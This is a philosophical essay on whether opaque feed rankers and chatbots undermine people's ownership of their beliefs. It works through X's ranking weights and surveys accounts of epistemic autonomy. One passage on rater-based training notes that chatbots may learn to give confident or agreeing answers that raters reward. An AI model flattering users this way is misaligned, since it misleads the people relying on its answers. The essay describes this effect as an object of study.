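# Epistemic autonomy and algorithmic opacity: whether hidden recommender and AI systems undermine reflective endorsement of beliefs

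## Beliefs, reflection and the systems that choose what people read

Epistemic autonomy means deciding for oneself what to look into, whom to trust and what to conclude. Philosophers have long asked what could take it away, usually using examples that involve other people, such as a propagandist or a hypnotist. Recommender systems and chatbots have added a different kind of case. A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to items and ranks them accordingly, while a chatbot writes answers on request. Both are examples of what scholars call algorithmic mediation, in which a computer system selects, ranks or writes the material from which a person forms beliefs. Few of the people who rely on these systems can explain how they work. The dispute is about whether this ignorance alone stops people from holding their beliefs as their own.

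Suppose a voter's city is about to hold a referendum on rent control. For two weeks she reads posts about it in her social media feed, many of them by strangers. On the last evening she asks a chatbot whether rent control works, reads four tidy paragraphs, and is now sure that rent control makes housing scarcer and that she will vote against it.

If a friend pressed her for her reasons, she could say that landlords take flats off the market and that builders stay away. If she goes over these reasons and still accepts the conclusion, she reflectively endorses it, which means she accepts the belief as her own after considering her reasons for it. Some theories of autonomy rest on this kind of endorsement, and others on reasons-responsiveness, the disposition to change a belief when given good reasons. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, treat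 each as part of what self-government involves.

Reflective access is a person's ability to find out, by reflection, the reasons for or causes of a belief. The voter can recall the arguments, but she cannot find out by reflection that some posts reached her because software predicted she would reply to them, or what the lower-ranked posts contained. Such facts are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the quality or completeness of one's evidence. They affect how much confidence the posts about rents deserve, but they are not evidence about rents themselves.

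### How a recommender builds a feed

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, describe much the same design on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. A cheap search collects candidate items, a heavier model ranks them, and a last pass adjusts the order, for instance to keep similar items apart. X is the easiest of these to follow in detail, because the company publishes code for its "For You" feed. In the description by X (2026), a request for the feed sets off these steps:

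1. The software loads the reader's recent activity (what she liked, answered and shared) and the list of accounts she follows.
2. It gathers candidates from two pools, recent posts by accounts she follows and posts by everyone else. For the second pool, one neural network turns her history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the software keeps the posts whose numbers best match hers.
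3. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from accounts or with words that she has muted.
4. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates how likely she is to respond to each remaining post in each of a range of ways, from liking it to reporting it.
5. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results, adjusts the total and sorts the posts by it.

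According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's blog post on the code, the system starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring, and shows 35.

The core of the score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of response *i* × predicted probability of response *i*)

In August 2026 X published the weights it uses. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists them. Suppose two posts on rent control compete for a place in the voter's feed. An account she follows posted a summary of housing research, and a stranger posted a sneering attack on supporters of rent control. The example below uses six of X's weights with invented probabilities.

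| Response | Weight | Summary: probability | Summary: contribution | Attack: probability | Attack: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.06 | 0.0300 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.02 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.06 | 0.3000 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.004 | 0.0800 | 0.004 | 0.0800 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.0432 | 0.002 | −0.0864 |
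| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.0023 | 0.00005 | −0.0117 |
| Sum | | | 0.1445 | | 0.3319 |
| After the 0.75 discount for accounts she does not follow | | | 0.1445 | | 0.2489 |

The voter is more likely to like the summary and more likely to dismiss or report the attack. The attack still ranks higher because a reply has ten times the weight of a like, and the model predicts that she will reply to it. The formula has a single term for replies, so angry and grateful replies count equally.

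According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for original posts when author and reader follow each other. If the author of the summary followed the voter back, the predicted reply would contribute 0.20 instead of 0.05. The summary would then score 0.2945 and come first, but the voter would see no explanation on her screen.

The weights multiply predictions about what one reader will do, not counts of what other readers did. Shortly after the release, people misread them by dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov explains that the average predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to affect the total.

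The predictions rest on the assumption, which Bonicalzi and colleagues spell out, that people who chose alike in the past will continue to do so. If the voter replies to the attack, her reply becomes data for the next round of predictions. Lazar and colleagues object that such behaviour tracks revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they happen to notice. It is a poor guide to considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. A system can therefore predict the voter's replies very accurately and still give her a different feed from the one she would have put together on reflection.

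### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time, rather than ranking finished posts. At each step, a neural network uses all the text so far to compute probabilities for the next fragment, and the chatbot draws one according to those probabilities. Several things shape the probabilities before the voter types her question.

The developer first trains the network on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. The finished model readily produces positions that appear often in that writing, but it gives little or no detail on views that people have argued mostly in a language with few speakers or on paper that nobody scanned.

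A network trained only in this way continues text without reliably answering questions, so developers train it further on human ratings. In the standard method, raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model then learns to give every answer a score *r*, such that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either one, and if answer A leads by one point, they choose it about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable. This reinforces whatever the raters reward, including a confident tone as well as accuracy. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot will produce more of them. Developers now also use other models to do part of the rating according to written principles, and those ratings depend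 heavily on who wrote the principles.

Next, the operator, which is the company that runs the service or a business that builds a product on it, places instructions ahead of the conversation. Users normally do not see these instructions. An instruction to stay neutral on ballot questions would change what the voter reads about rent control. So would an instruction to keep answers short, since qualifications are the easiest thing to cut.

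Many chatbots also store information about the user from earlier conversations and add it to the model's input. If the notes record that the voter lets out a flat, the answer may focus on landlords' costs. Her neighbour, a tenant, could ask the same question in the same words and get a different emphasis, and neither would see the other's answer. When the chatbot searches the web before replying, a search engine's ranking also affects the answer. The voter cannot tell from the four paragraphs on her screen what each of these influences contributed.

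### Where the opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who does not or cannot know the workings relevant to its output. The same feed may be opaque to a voter and fairly clear to an engineer. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, accordingly treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. He also quotes a stricter definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to anyone who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. By that standard almost everything is opaque, including a newspaper's editorial meeting. Müller requires only enough justification for the context, with more where the stakes are high.

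In a 2016 article on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three causes of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret, most people cannot read code, and some systems are so complex that even their makers cannot follow how they reach a result.

X's feed shows that these causes are separate, because the company has removed much of the secrecy but the lack of expertise remains. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, the company said it wanted people to be able to answer for themselves "why they see particular content". Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that users could give the code and their own account data to a language model to learn what affects the visibility of their posts. That may well work, but users would then have to trust the language model, which is also opaque.

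Complexity is harder to remove. X's engineers chose the weight of 5 for a reply, but a number like the 0.06 in the example above comes from a network that has learned from users' histories which posts draw which responses. X states that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. Even the readable part of the formula gives limited insight into its effects. In the 2023 version, the company multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned against reading this as two to four times the audience, because scores affect reach only through a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, and the true figure could be above or below that range.

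Chatbots are no easier to understand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes large language models, the networks behind chatbots, as opaque both in practice and in principle. Companies also retrain and adjust their systems often, so what a careful user learns about one may be false a few months later.

Müller classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge. Under "shallow" opacity, the user does not know how a system reached its output, but the institution that runs it knows or could find out. Secrecy and lack of expertise both cause this. Under "standard" or black-box opacity, the experts do not know either, even after research. Burrell's complexity is opacity of this kind. "Deep" opacity concerns what a body of data might reveal once someone combines it with other data or applies a method that does not exist yet. No expert can tell the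 voter today what her reading history will disclose about her. That undermines her consent to data collection, but it has much less to do with whether she is right about rent control.

There are also four different things the voter may not know. She may not know that a system is selecting posts at all, and may think the feed shows everything people posted, in order of time. One sentence of explanation would correct that. She may know about the selection but not the rule, for example that predicted replies weigh more than predicted likes. Even if she knew the rule, she would not know what it kept from her, because the weights do not list the thousands of candidates that never reached her screen. X has begun testing a tool that lets users download the labels that may have limited the visibility of their own posts. But Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that it is open only to people who wrote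 at least ten posts in the past month, so it does not help someone who mostly reads. Finally, she may not know how the model computes its numbers, which even the engineers do not understand much better than she does.

Some of these gaps in knowledge matter much more than others. The omitted posts are directly relevant to the voter's conclusion because they might have included the best case for rent control. How the network arrives at 0.06 is barely relevant, just as a reader can judge a newspaper's slant without knowing how the editor's brain works. A chatbot's omissions are harder to identify because there is no list of rejected answers, only an indefinite number that the model might have written. But the voter can get the opposing case from a chatbot within seconds if she thinks to ask for it.

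### The argument from opacity

The worry about the voter generalises into an argument:

1. A person's belief is autonomous only if the person can reflectively endorse it.
2. To endorse a belief reflectively, a person needs access to the facts that bear on how good their reasons are, including facts about how the material behind the belief reached them.
3. People form many beliefs from material that recommender systems and chatbots select or write.
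4. These systems are opaque, so their users do not or cannot know those facts.
5. Therefore people cannot reflectively endorse many of their beliefs (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. Therefore many of their beliefs are not autonomous (from 1 and 5).

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 3 is hard to deny, although "many" needs a number. Whether premise 1 is true depends on the theory of autonomy, and someone who thinks autonomy requires only reasons-responsiveness will reject it. The philosophers Boaz Miller and Isaac Record made a related argument in 2013 about whether beliefs people form from personalised search are justified.

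Premise 2 is the main problem because, as stated, it rules out far too many beliefs. Most people learned that the Earth goes round the Sun from a teacher or a book they have forgotten, and they know nothing about how the school chose that book. Nobody concludes from this that the belief is not theirs. Bonicalzi and colleagues make a parallel point about action, that on any plausible account an autonomous person need not be free of every outside influence.

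A defender of the argument can retreat to a weaker demand. Perhaps a person need not know where their material came from, as long as no hidden fact about its origin would make them give up the belief if they learned it. This version no longer rules out beliefs learned from a schoolbook, but it also means that opacity alone is not enough to establish premise 4. Whether the hidden facts would change the person's mind depends on what the system did. If the voter's feed happened to carry a fair sample of the arguments, learning how it was selected would not make her give up her belief.

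Some will find this too lenient and argue that opacity does some harm even when the system behaves well. Suppose two voters hold the same belief on the same grounds, and both have fair feeds. One checked that her feed was fair, while the other was lucky and had no way to check. The second voter seems to be in a worse position. But the harm to her is the loss of a safeguard, which is less serious than holding a belief that is not her own.

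Opacity also tends to occur together with other faults, which makes it easy to blame for their effects. A feed may be biased towards one side, a chatbot may be unusually persuasive, and a user may come to depend on either one and stop checking. Each of these can happen without secrecy. A party newspaper, for example, is biased but prints its affiliation on its masthead. A secret ranking rule may also produce a balanced feed. So if a feed with a hidden ranking rule shifts opinions in an experiment, that alone does not show that secrecy caused the shift. To isolate the effect of opacity, researchers would have to show two groups the same posts in the same order and explain the selection to only one of them.

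### What a study has to measure

The weaker form of the argument predicts that the system changed what people like the voter believe, that they did not notice, and that they would give up the belief if they knew. Testing this prediction requires three measurements.

The first is whether the belief changed. To find out, researchers need a randomly chosen comparison group that reads a chronological feed or uses no chatbot, since two weeks of campaigning would have changed the voter's opinion anyway. Suppose that support for rent control ends at 42 on a 100-point scale among users of the ranked feed and at 50 in the comparison group. The ranking then lowered support by 8 points on average. The comparison also detects a feed that keeps its users' opinions the same while other people's change, which asking users before and after would miss. Researchers cannot tell from it which individuals the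 ranking affected, and this complicates what follows because awareness and endorsement belong to individuals.

The next thing to measure is awareness, meaning whether the person noticed the influence. Influence is covert if the person affected does not notice it at the time. Researchers can ask participants what shaped their view, or how far the feed moved them, and compare the answers with the measured effect. The timing of the question matters, because someone may notice a slant while reading and forget it within a week. General questionnaires about autonomy do not measure this awareness. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, noted that there was no agreed measure of autonomy for recommenders and proposed adapting the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological scale with parts on acting in line with oneself, taking an interest in one's own experience,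 and resisting control. Such a scale may well identify people who feel pushed around, but a person under covert influence does not feel pushed and could score high.

The last is informed endorsement, meaning whether the person still accepts the belief after learning how it was produced, including what a system selected or wrote. Researchers would tell the voter how the ranking worked, show her some of what it left out, and ask again about rent control. If she keeps her view, the belief passes the test even though the influence was covert. If she drops it, hers is the kind of case the argument depends on. Her answer needs careful interpretation, though. She may cling to an opinion because she has already defended it to friends, or abandon a sound one because she dislikes hearing that an algorithm steered her, as most people would. The new posts may also persuade her, whatever she thinks of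 the ranking. One remedy is to give the same explanation and extra posts to people with chronological feeds, tell them truthfully that their feeds were chronological, and measure how far their views shift.

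## Philosophical accounts of what makes a belief one's own

The argument from opacity depends on the premise that reflective endorsement is necessary for autonomy, but philosophers have defended at least four other conditions. These concern whether the person found things out alone, whether she would respond to good reasons, where the belief came from, and how well she decides whom to trust. Philosophers first did most of this work on actions and desires, in debates about free will and moral responsibility, and later extended it to beliefs. Whether the voter's ignorance of her feed matters depends a good deal on which condition is right.

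### Self-reliance

On an old view, an autonomous thinker works everything out alone. Matheson and Lougheed find this view in Descartes and Locke in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection of essays on epistemic autonomy, and quote two recent descriptions of such a thinker. Elizabeth Fricker (2006) describes a person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and relies only on her own faculties. Linda Zagzebski (2007) describes one who demands proof she can check herself and never believes anything on testimony, that is, because someone told her.

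The ideal suits experts within their own field. Matheson's *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* gives the example of several doctors who examine the same patient. If each reaches the same diagnosis independently, their agreement is stronger evidence than a diagnosis they worked out together.

Neither Fricker nor Zagzebski thinks people should live this way in general. Fricker writes that anyone who tried would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". Nobody has the time or ability to check more than a small fraction of what they believe. The voter could not survey every rent in her city, and even if she tried, she would have to take tenants' word for what they pay.

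Milder versions of the ideal are easier to accept. Sanford Goldberg holds that an autonomous person judges on reasons she has, whose significance she appreciates, and which she could explain if asked. Thomas Scanlon allowed her to rely on other people's judgement, provided she can give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and weighs it against contrary evidence. Scanlon's version bears directly on hidden filters because it requires her to know something about her sources.

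Once we abandon strict self-reliance, it is hard to say why people should think for themselves at all. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, calls this the puzzle of epistemic autonomy. If someone can effortlessly look up opinions that she considers at least as reliable as her own, and all she wants is the truth, it is unclear what reason she has to examine the question herself. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, compares her to an amateur baker whom Martha Stewart has offered to help. Stewart should make the dessert if she can, and if it is too hard for her, the amateur will not manage it either. Some philosophers accept the apparent consequence that people in this position should not think for themselves. Michael Huemer has argued that critical thinking is irresponsible in such cases because it is less reliable than asking an expert.

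Matheson argues that people should defer to experts but should not merely defer. A logic student can know that a rule is valid because her professor told her, but seeing why it is valid gives her an understanding that the professor's word alone could not. Knowing the reasons for a belief also helps a person judge how new information affects it. Suppose Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so, and then learns that some nutrition studies were badly flawed. He cannot tell whether this undermines his belief, because he doesn't know whether his source relied on those studies. Even a failed inquiry may leave someone with a grasp of the debate and some humility about her own abilities. But if her conclusion conflicts with expert opinion, Matheson holds that she is not justified in believing it.

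Dellsén doubts that understanding solves the puzzle. A teacher could show a student how the spread of a disease depends on the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, and the student could grasp the connection perfectly without asking whether the teacher was right. Understanding therefore requires thought but not necessarily critical evaluation. Dellsén's answer is that expert consensus is more reliable when the people whom others consult think independently, so the benefit goes mainly to others. This gives doctors a good reason to think for themselves but gives the voter very little. Dellsén's objection is weaker against Bill's case, because working out how a flawed study bears on one's belief is itself critical evaluation, and laypeople have to do it constantly.

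### Reflective endorsement

In a 1971 article on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt compared two addicts who crave a drug. One hates the craving and wants it not to move him, while the other is happy to have it. Frankfurt proposed that a desire is truly a person's own when she wants it to move her to act. This is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about another desire. By this standard, the craving belongs to the willing addict but is something like an outside force in the unwilling one.

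Christine Korsgaard wrote in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that a person who perceives something has a strong impulse to believe it, but can step back and ask whether she should. On her account, the impulse gives the person a reason to believe only if she endorses it on reflection.

Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires has to be modified before it can apply to belief. A shopkeeper may want to believe that his business is sound, but wanting to believe it does nothing to support the belief. The second-order attitude therefore has to be a judgement that one's reasons for the belief are good. Desires and beliefs also respond differently when endorsement fails. The unwilling addict still craves the drug, whereas someone who decides that she has no good reason for a belief has usually begun to give it up.

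With this change, Frankfurt's condition becomes the reflective endorsement that the argument from opacity requires. The condition is most plausible for someone who notices that she picked up a low opinion of a neighbouring town from her parents, looks for grounds, finds none and drops it. The beliefs that remain after such a review seem to be hers in a way the prejudice was not. She can also do this review without knowing anything about her past.

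This last feature makes the account vulnerable, as a 1990 case from Keith Lehrer helps to show. A surgeon implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head. It measures the air temperature accurately and makes him think of it. Truetemp does not know the device exists. He finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees, accepts the thought without reflection, and is right. Most philosophers deny that he knows the temperature, even though his beliefs about it are as accurate as a good thermometer's readings.

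Lehrer explained Truetemp's lack of knowledge by saying that he has no belief about whether his temperature thoughts are reliable. Carter (2020), in *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, tests this explanation by imagining a device that also makes Truetemp believe these thoughts are reliable and base his temperature beliefs on that belief. He can now review his reasons and approve of them. Yet if he lacked knowledge when the device forced one belief on him, it is hard to see how he gains it when the device forces two. Others have proposed that knowledge must come from an ability integrated with the rest of a person's thinking, so Carter's next device rewires Truetemp's mind until the ability is integrated. Carter concludes that knowledge requires autonomy as a separate condition, in addition to justification.

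Carter adapts a second case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann and Beth both believe that Cicero's scribe was named Tiro. Ann read it in a book, while Beth believes it because scientists brainwashed her until everything in her mind about Roman history matched Ann's. If Ann considers her reasons and endorses the belief, Beth will do the same, since the scientists copied those attitudes too. An account based only on a person's present state of mind must therefore treat the two women alike. Carter thinks this is plainly wrong and concludes that such accounts fail.

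Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, is not convinced by Beth's case. If Beth is really Ann's mental duplicate, her belief rests on her capacity to respond to evidence, just as Ann's does, so she knows about Tiro, however strangely she acquired the belief. If the brainwashing still influences her belief, she is not a duplicate. Sylvan compares her to a loyal North Korean who watches state television out of patriotism and learns the local weather from it. This reply fairly defends accounts that look at how a person reasons, but it does not defend accounts based on endorsement. Sylvan agrees with Carter that someone who can implant a belief can also implant approval of it.

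Consent does not obviously make a belief one's own either. Carter notes that a driver who chose to take hallucinogens is responsible for the crash, while a driver whom someone drugged is not. But Truetemp would know no more about the temperature if he had paid for the operation. By the same reasoning, accepting a feed's terms of use would not make the resulting beliefs any more the user's own. Tweedt (2022), reviewing Carter's book *Autonomous knowledge*, raises the opposing case of a student who signs up for a course with a professor she takes to be reliable, passively absorbs what he says, and still gains knowledge. The difference may be that she chose the professor on evidence of his reliability rather than merely agreeing to be taught.

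### Kornblith's case against reflection

Hilary Kornblith's *On Reflection* (2012) argues that philosophers have greatly overrated reflection. Kornblith mainly targets the view that knowledge or justified belief depends on reflection, but the objections also threaten any account that bases autonomy on endorsement.

One objection is that good belief does not require reflection. A squirrel that sees an acorn and believes there is one has responded correctly to its evidence, though it has never reflected on anything. Adults form most of their beliefs this way too, and if only examined beliefs were justified, people would know very little. A defender of endorsement can accept this as a point about knowledge, since a squirrel may know where the acorn is without governing its own beliefs. But a similar problem arises for ownership, because the voter has never examined most of her beliefs and would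 be surprised to hear that they are not hers.

Requiring a person to endorse her beliefs also leads to a regress. To endorse a belief, she must judge that her reasons for it are good. That judgement is also a belief, so she must endorse it too, and so on. In Kornblith's words, "No amount of reflective scrutiny is enough". Wherever she stops, all her endorsements depend on a judgement she has not examined.

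In *Reflection On*, Smithies builds on a proposal by William Alston to answer the objection that requiring reflection demands too much. A justified belief must be one that would survive reflection when held on the person's actual grounds, but the person need not have reflected on it. Smithies also drops the requirement that the person be able to reflect, and asks instead what an idealised counterpart with the same evidence would conclude. A child's belief that the cat is on the mat passes this test, while the belief of a man who suddenly feels sure, for no reason he knows of, that the president is in New York fails it. Because the test doesn't require actual reflection, it also weakens the regress, since nobody has to complete an endless series of judgements.

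The voter's idealised counterpart reasons better than she does but has the same evidence, and so knows no more about her feed. If the posts she sees support her conclusion and nothing makes her suspicious, her belief will survive this reflection whatever the hidden filter left out. A test of informed endorsement adds the missing facts and can give a different result.

Kornblith also argues that reflection does not make beliefs more reliable. Ambardekar lays out part of the reasoning in *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection*. Reflection is reliable only if people can reliably identify the reasons for which they hold their beliefs. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about these reasons and invent respectable ones after the fact. Reflection is therefore unreliable, and it has little value if methods of forming beliefs are valuable only for their reliability.

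Ambardekar accepts the psychology for the sake of argument but rejects the requirement. Kornblith's own example of a reflective juror shows why. To decide whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict, the juror has to assess how the evidence bears on the verdict, but he does not need to know what caused his present opinion. The voter can likewise check whether figures on new building support her view of rent control without knowing why she finds it attractive. She may discover that the posts she has seen are weak evidence, though this check will not reveal any posts that are missing.

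Another objection is that reflection seldom leads people to change their minds for the better. Ambardekar accepts that reflection should be judged by whether it improves people's views, but takes no position on whether solitary reflection does. In Ambardekar's view, the evidence does not cover reflection that people do together, by asking each other for reasons and objecting to the answers. Reflecting with others is particularly useful when feeds are filtered. Someone reflecting alone has only what her feed gave her, whereas a friend who reads different things can supply an argument she has never seen. If both use similar feeds, they may have missed the same arguments.

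### Responsiveness to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tied moral responsibility to what they called guidance control. A person has it when her action comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. When she acts from that mechanism, she must recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern, and in at least some circumstances a good reason to act otherwise must lead her to do so.

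Applied to belief, the condition requires that the process sustaining a belief be the person's own and that it would lead her to revise the belief if she met good reasons against it. This suits people who learn without ever reflecting on their beliefs. A farmer who expects rain, sees the barometer rise and changes his plans has governed his belief well without endorsing anything. The condition also explains what is wrong with someone whom no evidence could move, even if he sincerely approves of his opinions. Because it requires no layers of judgement, it avoids Kornblith's regress.

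A surgeon could install a mechanism that responds well to evidence, so an account also has to say what makes a mechanism one's own. Fischer and Ravizza's answer involves how people see themselves. Tweedt examines a related condition in Carter's book, that a person owns a mechanism if she reasonably sees herself as the source of its results and a fair target of praise and blame for them. Tweedt objects that a device could give Truetemp these attitudes too, along with reasons for them. To fix this, Tweedt suggests requiring that he actually be the source, whatever he thinks. This avoids the problem but again raises the question of what makes someone the source.

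The account has another limitation, which matters more in the voter case than in the surgery case. Responsiveness is a disposition, so the voter can be fully responsive to reasons and still never encounter a good reason to change her mind. Defenders may reply that she is badly informed but still makes up her own mind. Matheson and Lougheed describe a similar case in which a judge withholds prejudicial evidence from a juror, Sally, to help her reach the correct verdict. They think Sally lacks autonomy in at least some sense, because others select the evidence and she has no say. If they are right, selection alone can reduce autonomy. Opacity would not explain Sally's loss, because jurors generally know that judges exclude evidence.

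### The history of a belief

Beth's trouble seems to lie in how she acquired her belief. John Christman proposed a condition that takes history into account by way of the person's own reaction to it. An attitude is autonomous if the person:

1. is able to reflect on it adequately;
2. has some alternative in mind, so that she can realistically imagine not having the attitude;
3. would not feel alienated from it if she reflected on it in the light of a minimally adequate account of how it developed.

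Christman's best-known example is a woman who was severely abused as a child and has since rejected many of the habits she traces to her abuser. She still loves playing the piano but has forgotten that her abuser taught her. If she would feel alienated from her playing on learning this, her playing is not autonomous now, even though she plays contentedly. Her situation closely resembles that of someone whose beliefs were shaped by a hidden system. A test of informed endorsement is in effect an experimental version of Christman's third clause.

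Carter adapts the condition to belief and finds several faults with it. Suppose Truetemp learns yesterday's temperature from an expert meteorologist. A meteorologist mistreated him as a child, so when he discovers the source, he wants nothing to do with the belief. It would be strange if his grievance deprived him of knowledge. Suppose instead that Truetemp is enthusiastic about merging humans with machines and is delighted to learn about the implant. His views on technology should not decide whether the device's output counts as his knowledge. The second clause also causes trouble with mathematics, because nobody can realistically imagine that a simple proven truth is false.

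Christman intended the condition for a different kind of autonomy, so these cases do not refute his original proposal, but they do suggest how to improve it for beliefs. Alienation could count only when the belief's history gives the person good reason to doubt it. Alienation based on the childhood grievance or a mere dislike of algorithms would then not count. The voter's belief would fail the condition if the software had kept strong counter-evidence from her, because that would give her reason to doubt her conclusion.

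Carter's own condition does without the person's reaction. In its final form, which also appears in the 2022 book, a belief is autonomous if and only if its history is free of compulsion. A history involves compulsion when both of these clauses hold:

1. the person acquired the belief in a way that bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive competences;
2. as a result of this, she cannot easily enough shed the belief.

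Carter reached this wording by revising a simpler one. The word "pre-empted" covers a device that surgeons implant in infancy, before there are any competences to bypass. Carter replaced "faculties" with "competences" to handle two versions of Truetemp. One approves each future belief while very drunk, and the other is sober but has no information and flips a coin. Both use their faculties, but not competently. A competence, in the sense Carter takes from Ernest Sosa, requires a skill, a person in fit shape to use it, and a suitable situation. "Easily enough" excludes remote possibilities, such as a bolt of lightning that happens to rearrange Truetemp's brain.

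The shedding clause rests on another version of the story, in which Truetemp can drop his temperature beliefs whenever he judges them false. He examines them freely, finds that the mechanism behind them is reliable, and keeps them. Carter thinks Truetemp may well know the temperature now, although he didn't acquire the beliefs through his own competences.

Tweedt argues that this clause counts too many beliefs as autonomous. Anyone who would give up a belief on meeting strong counter-evidence can easily shed it, so the belief counts as autonomous even if someone else implanted it. For example, a device might rebuild Truetemp's whole way of thinking without his permission and make him drop beliefs when he meets enough evidence against them. His beliefs would pass the test, yet Carter denies that he is autonomous in such a case. Tweedt recommends keeping the clause about bypassing and deleting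 the one about shedding.

Small children absorb many beliefs before they can assess them, and some of these surely become their own once they have grown up and checked them. A condition based only on how a belief was acquired would rule this out. Sylvan suggests a better condition, which is that the person formed or maintained the belief through her competence. An implanted belief can then become hers if she keeps it after real scrutiny, but not merely because she is able to drop it. Sylvan adds that autonomy would no longer be a separate condition on knowledge, since Sosa already holds that to know something is to be right through competence.

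In *Partially Autonomous Belief*, Schwengerer objects to treating bypassing as all or nothing. In an experiment that Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz published in 1999, people were more likely to judge statements such as "Lima is in Peru" true when the colour of the text made it easy to read. Readers presumably also used their knowledge of geography, so their judgements came partly from competence and partly from an effect unrelated to truth. Schwengerer concludes that autonomy comes in degrees. That seems more realistic than a sharp line, since hardly anything people read bypasses their competence entirely, as a brain implant would.

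### Judgement and community

Other philosophers treat autonomy as a quality of thinkers and their communities, and only indirectly of single beliefs. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood (2007) start from the fact that teachers, critics and traditions all guide a person's thinking. They call such influences hetero-regulators. An autonomous person accepts guidance that she understands and has actively made her own, and resists guidance that remains alien to her. A good example is a scientist who has absorbed her discipline's standards and applies them intelligently.

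Matheson objects with a case from Marina Oshana. Harriet is a homemaker who happily defers to her husband in everything because the people around her have taught her that she is inferior to him. She has thoroughly internalised this guidance, and the women's movement is among the voices that seem alien to her. By Roberts and Wood's standard she is autonomous, though she is a victim of indoctrination. Her case is an everyday counterpart of Beth's and has more force because it doesn't involve scientists.

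Matheson concludes that an autonomous thinker has to listen to the right voices, not simply to those she has embraced. Matheson also argues that trying hard is not enough, because people's best efforts sometimes go badly wrong. This is an objection to a later account by Zagzebski, in which autonomy consists in conscientious self-reflection. On Matheson's own account, the autonomous person tends to judge well when and how to rely on her own thinking and on that of others, conducts her inquiries accordingly, and does so because she loves the truth and cares about things like knowledge and understanding.

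The virtue of autonomy lies between two faults. The Maverick insists on working out everything himself, so he knows little and makes mistakes that others could have caught. The Codependent asks other people what to think and even whom to ask. Matheson locates autonomy in inquiry because people control how they inquire much more than what they end up believing, just as a job applicant controls her application but not whether she gets the job. The account does little to settle whether a particular belief is someone's own, because a person may reason better or worse than usual on a given occasion. It also leaves open what good judgement requires when someone cannot inspect the source she is judging.

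Relational accounts hold that autonomy consists partly in a person's dealings with others. In Catherine Elgin's version, as Matheson and Lougheed summarise it, autonomous people govern themselves by norms that thinkers in their community justify to one another. According to New Books Network, Elgin's *Epistemic Ecology* (2025) describes people who rely on shared standards to correct themselves and who help to improve those standards. A laboratory whose members argue over what counts as an adequate sample fits this account well. Harriet's village is a harder case, because her neighbours may all agree that wives should defer. Elgin could answer that a norm must be justifiable to Harriet too, but Harriet's upbringing has already inclined her to accept bad justifications.

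Some philosophers go further and make dependence part of the ideal. Levy's *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023) calls the word "autonomy" misleading because handling testimony well means thinking with other people. Carter and Levy's book *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (published in October 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project page) argues that any autonomy worth having requires dependence on other people, tools and technology. If they are right, using a recommender or a chatbot does not in itself threaten autonomy, and the worry has to be about using one that nobody can properly assess.

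### One belief under each account

During the campaign the voter comes to believe, correctly, that rents in her city have risen faster than wages over the past ten years. Several posts in her feed gave figures from the national statistics office, and she checked that the figures supported the claim. She thinks the feed shows every post in chronological order and does not know that software chose the ones she saw. As it happens, the software left out nothing that counts against the belief.

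| Account | Is the belief her own? | Does the filter's opacity matter in itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict self-reliance | No, because she took the figures on trust. | No. She would also fail if she had read them in a newspaper. |
| Scanlon's milder version | Only in part. She has reasons to trust the statistics office but no sound reason to trust the selection. | Yes, so far as her belief depends on the selection being fair. |
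| Reflective endorsement | Yes, if she need only consider her reasons about rents and wages. | Only if endorsement also requires knowing how those reasons reached her. |
| Reasons-responsiveness | Yes, if she would change her mind on seeing better figures. | No. |
| Christman's condition | Probably yes, since the full story gives her no reason to reject the belief. | No. The test supplies the hidden facts and asks how she would react. |
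| Carter's condition | Yes. She used her competences and could drop the belief. | No. |
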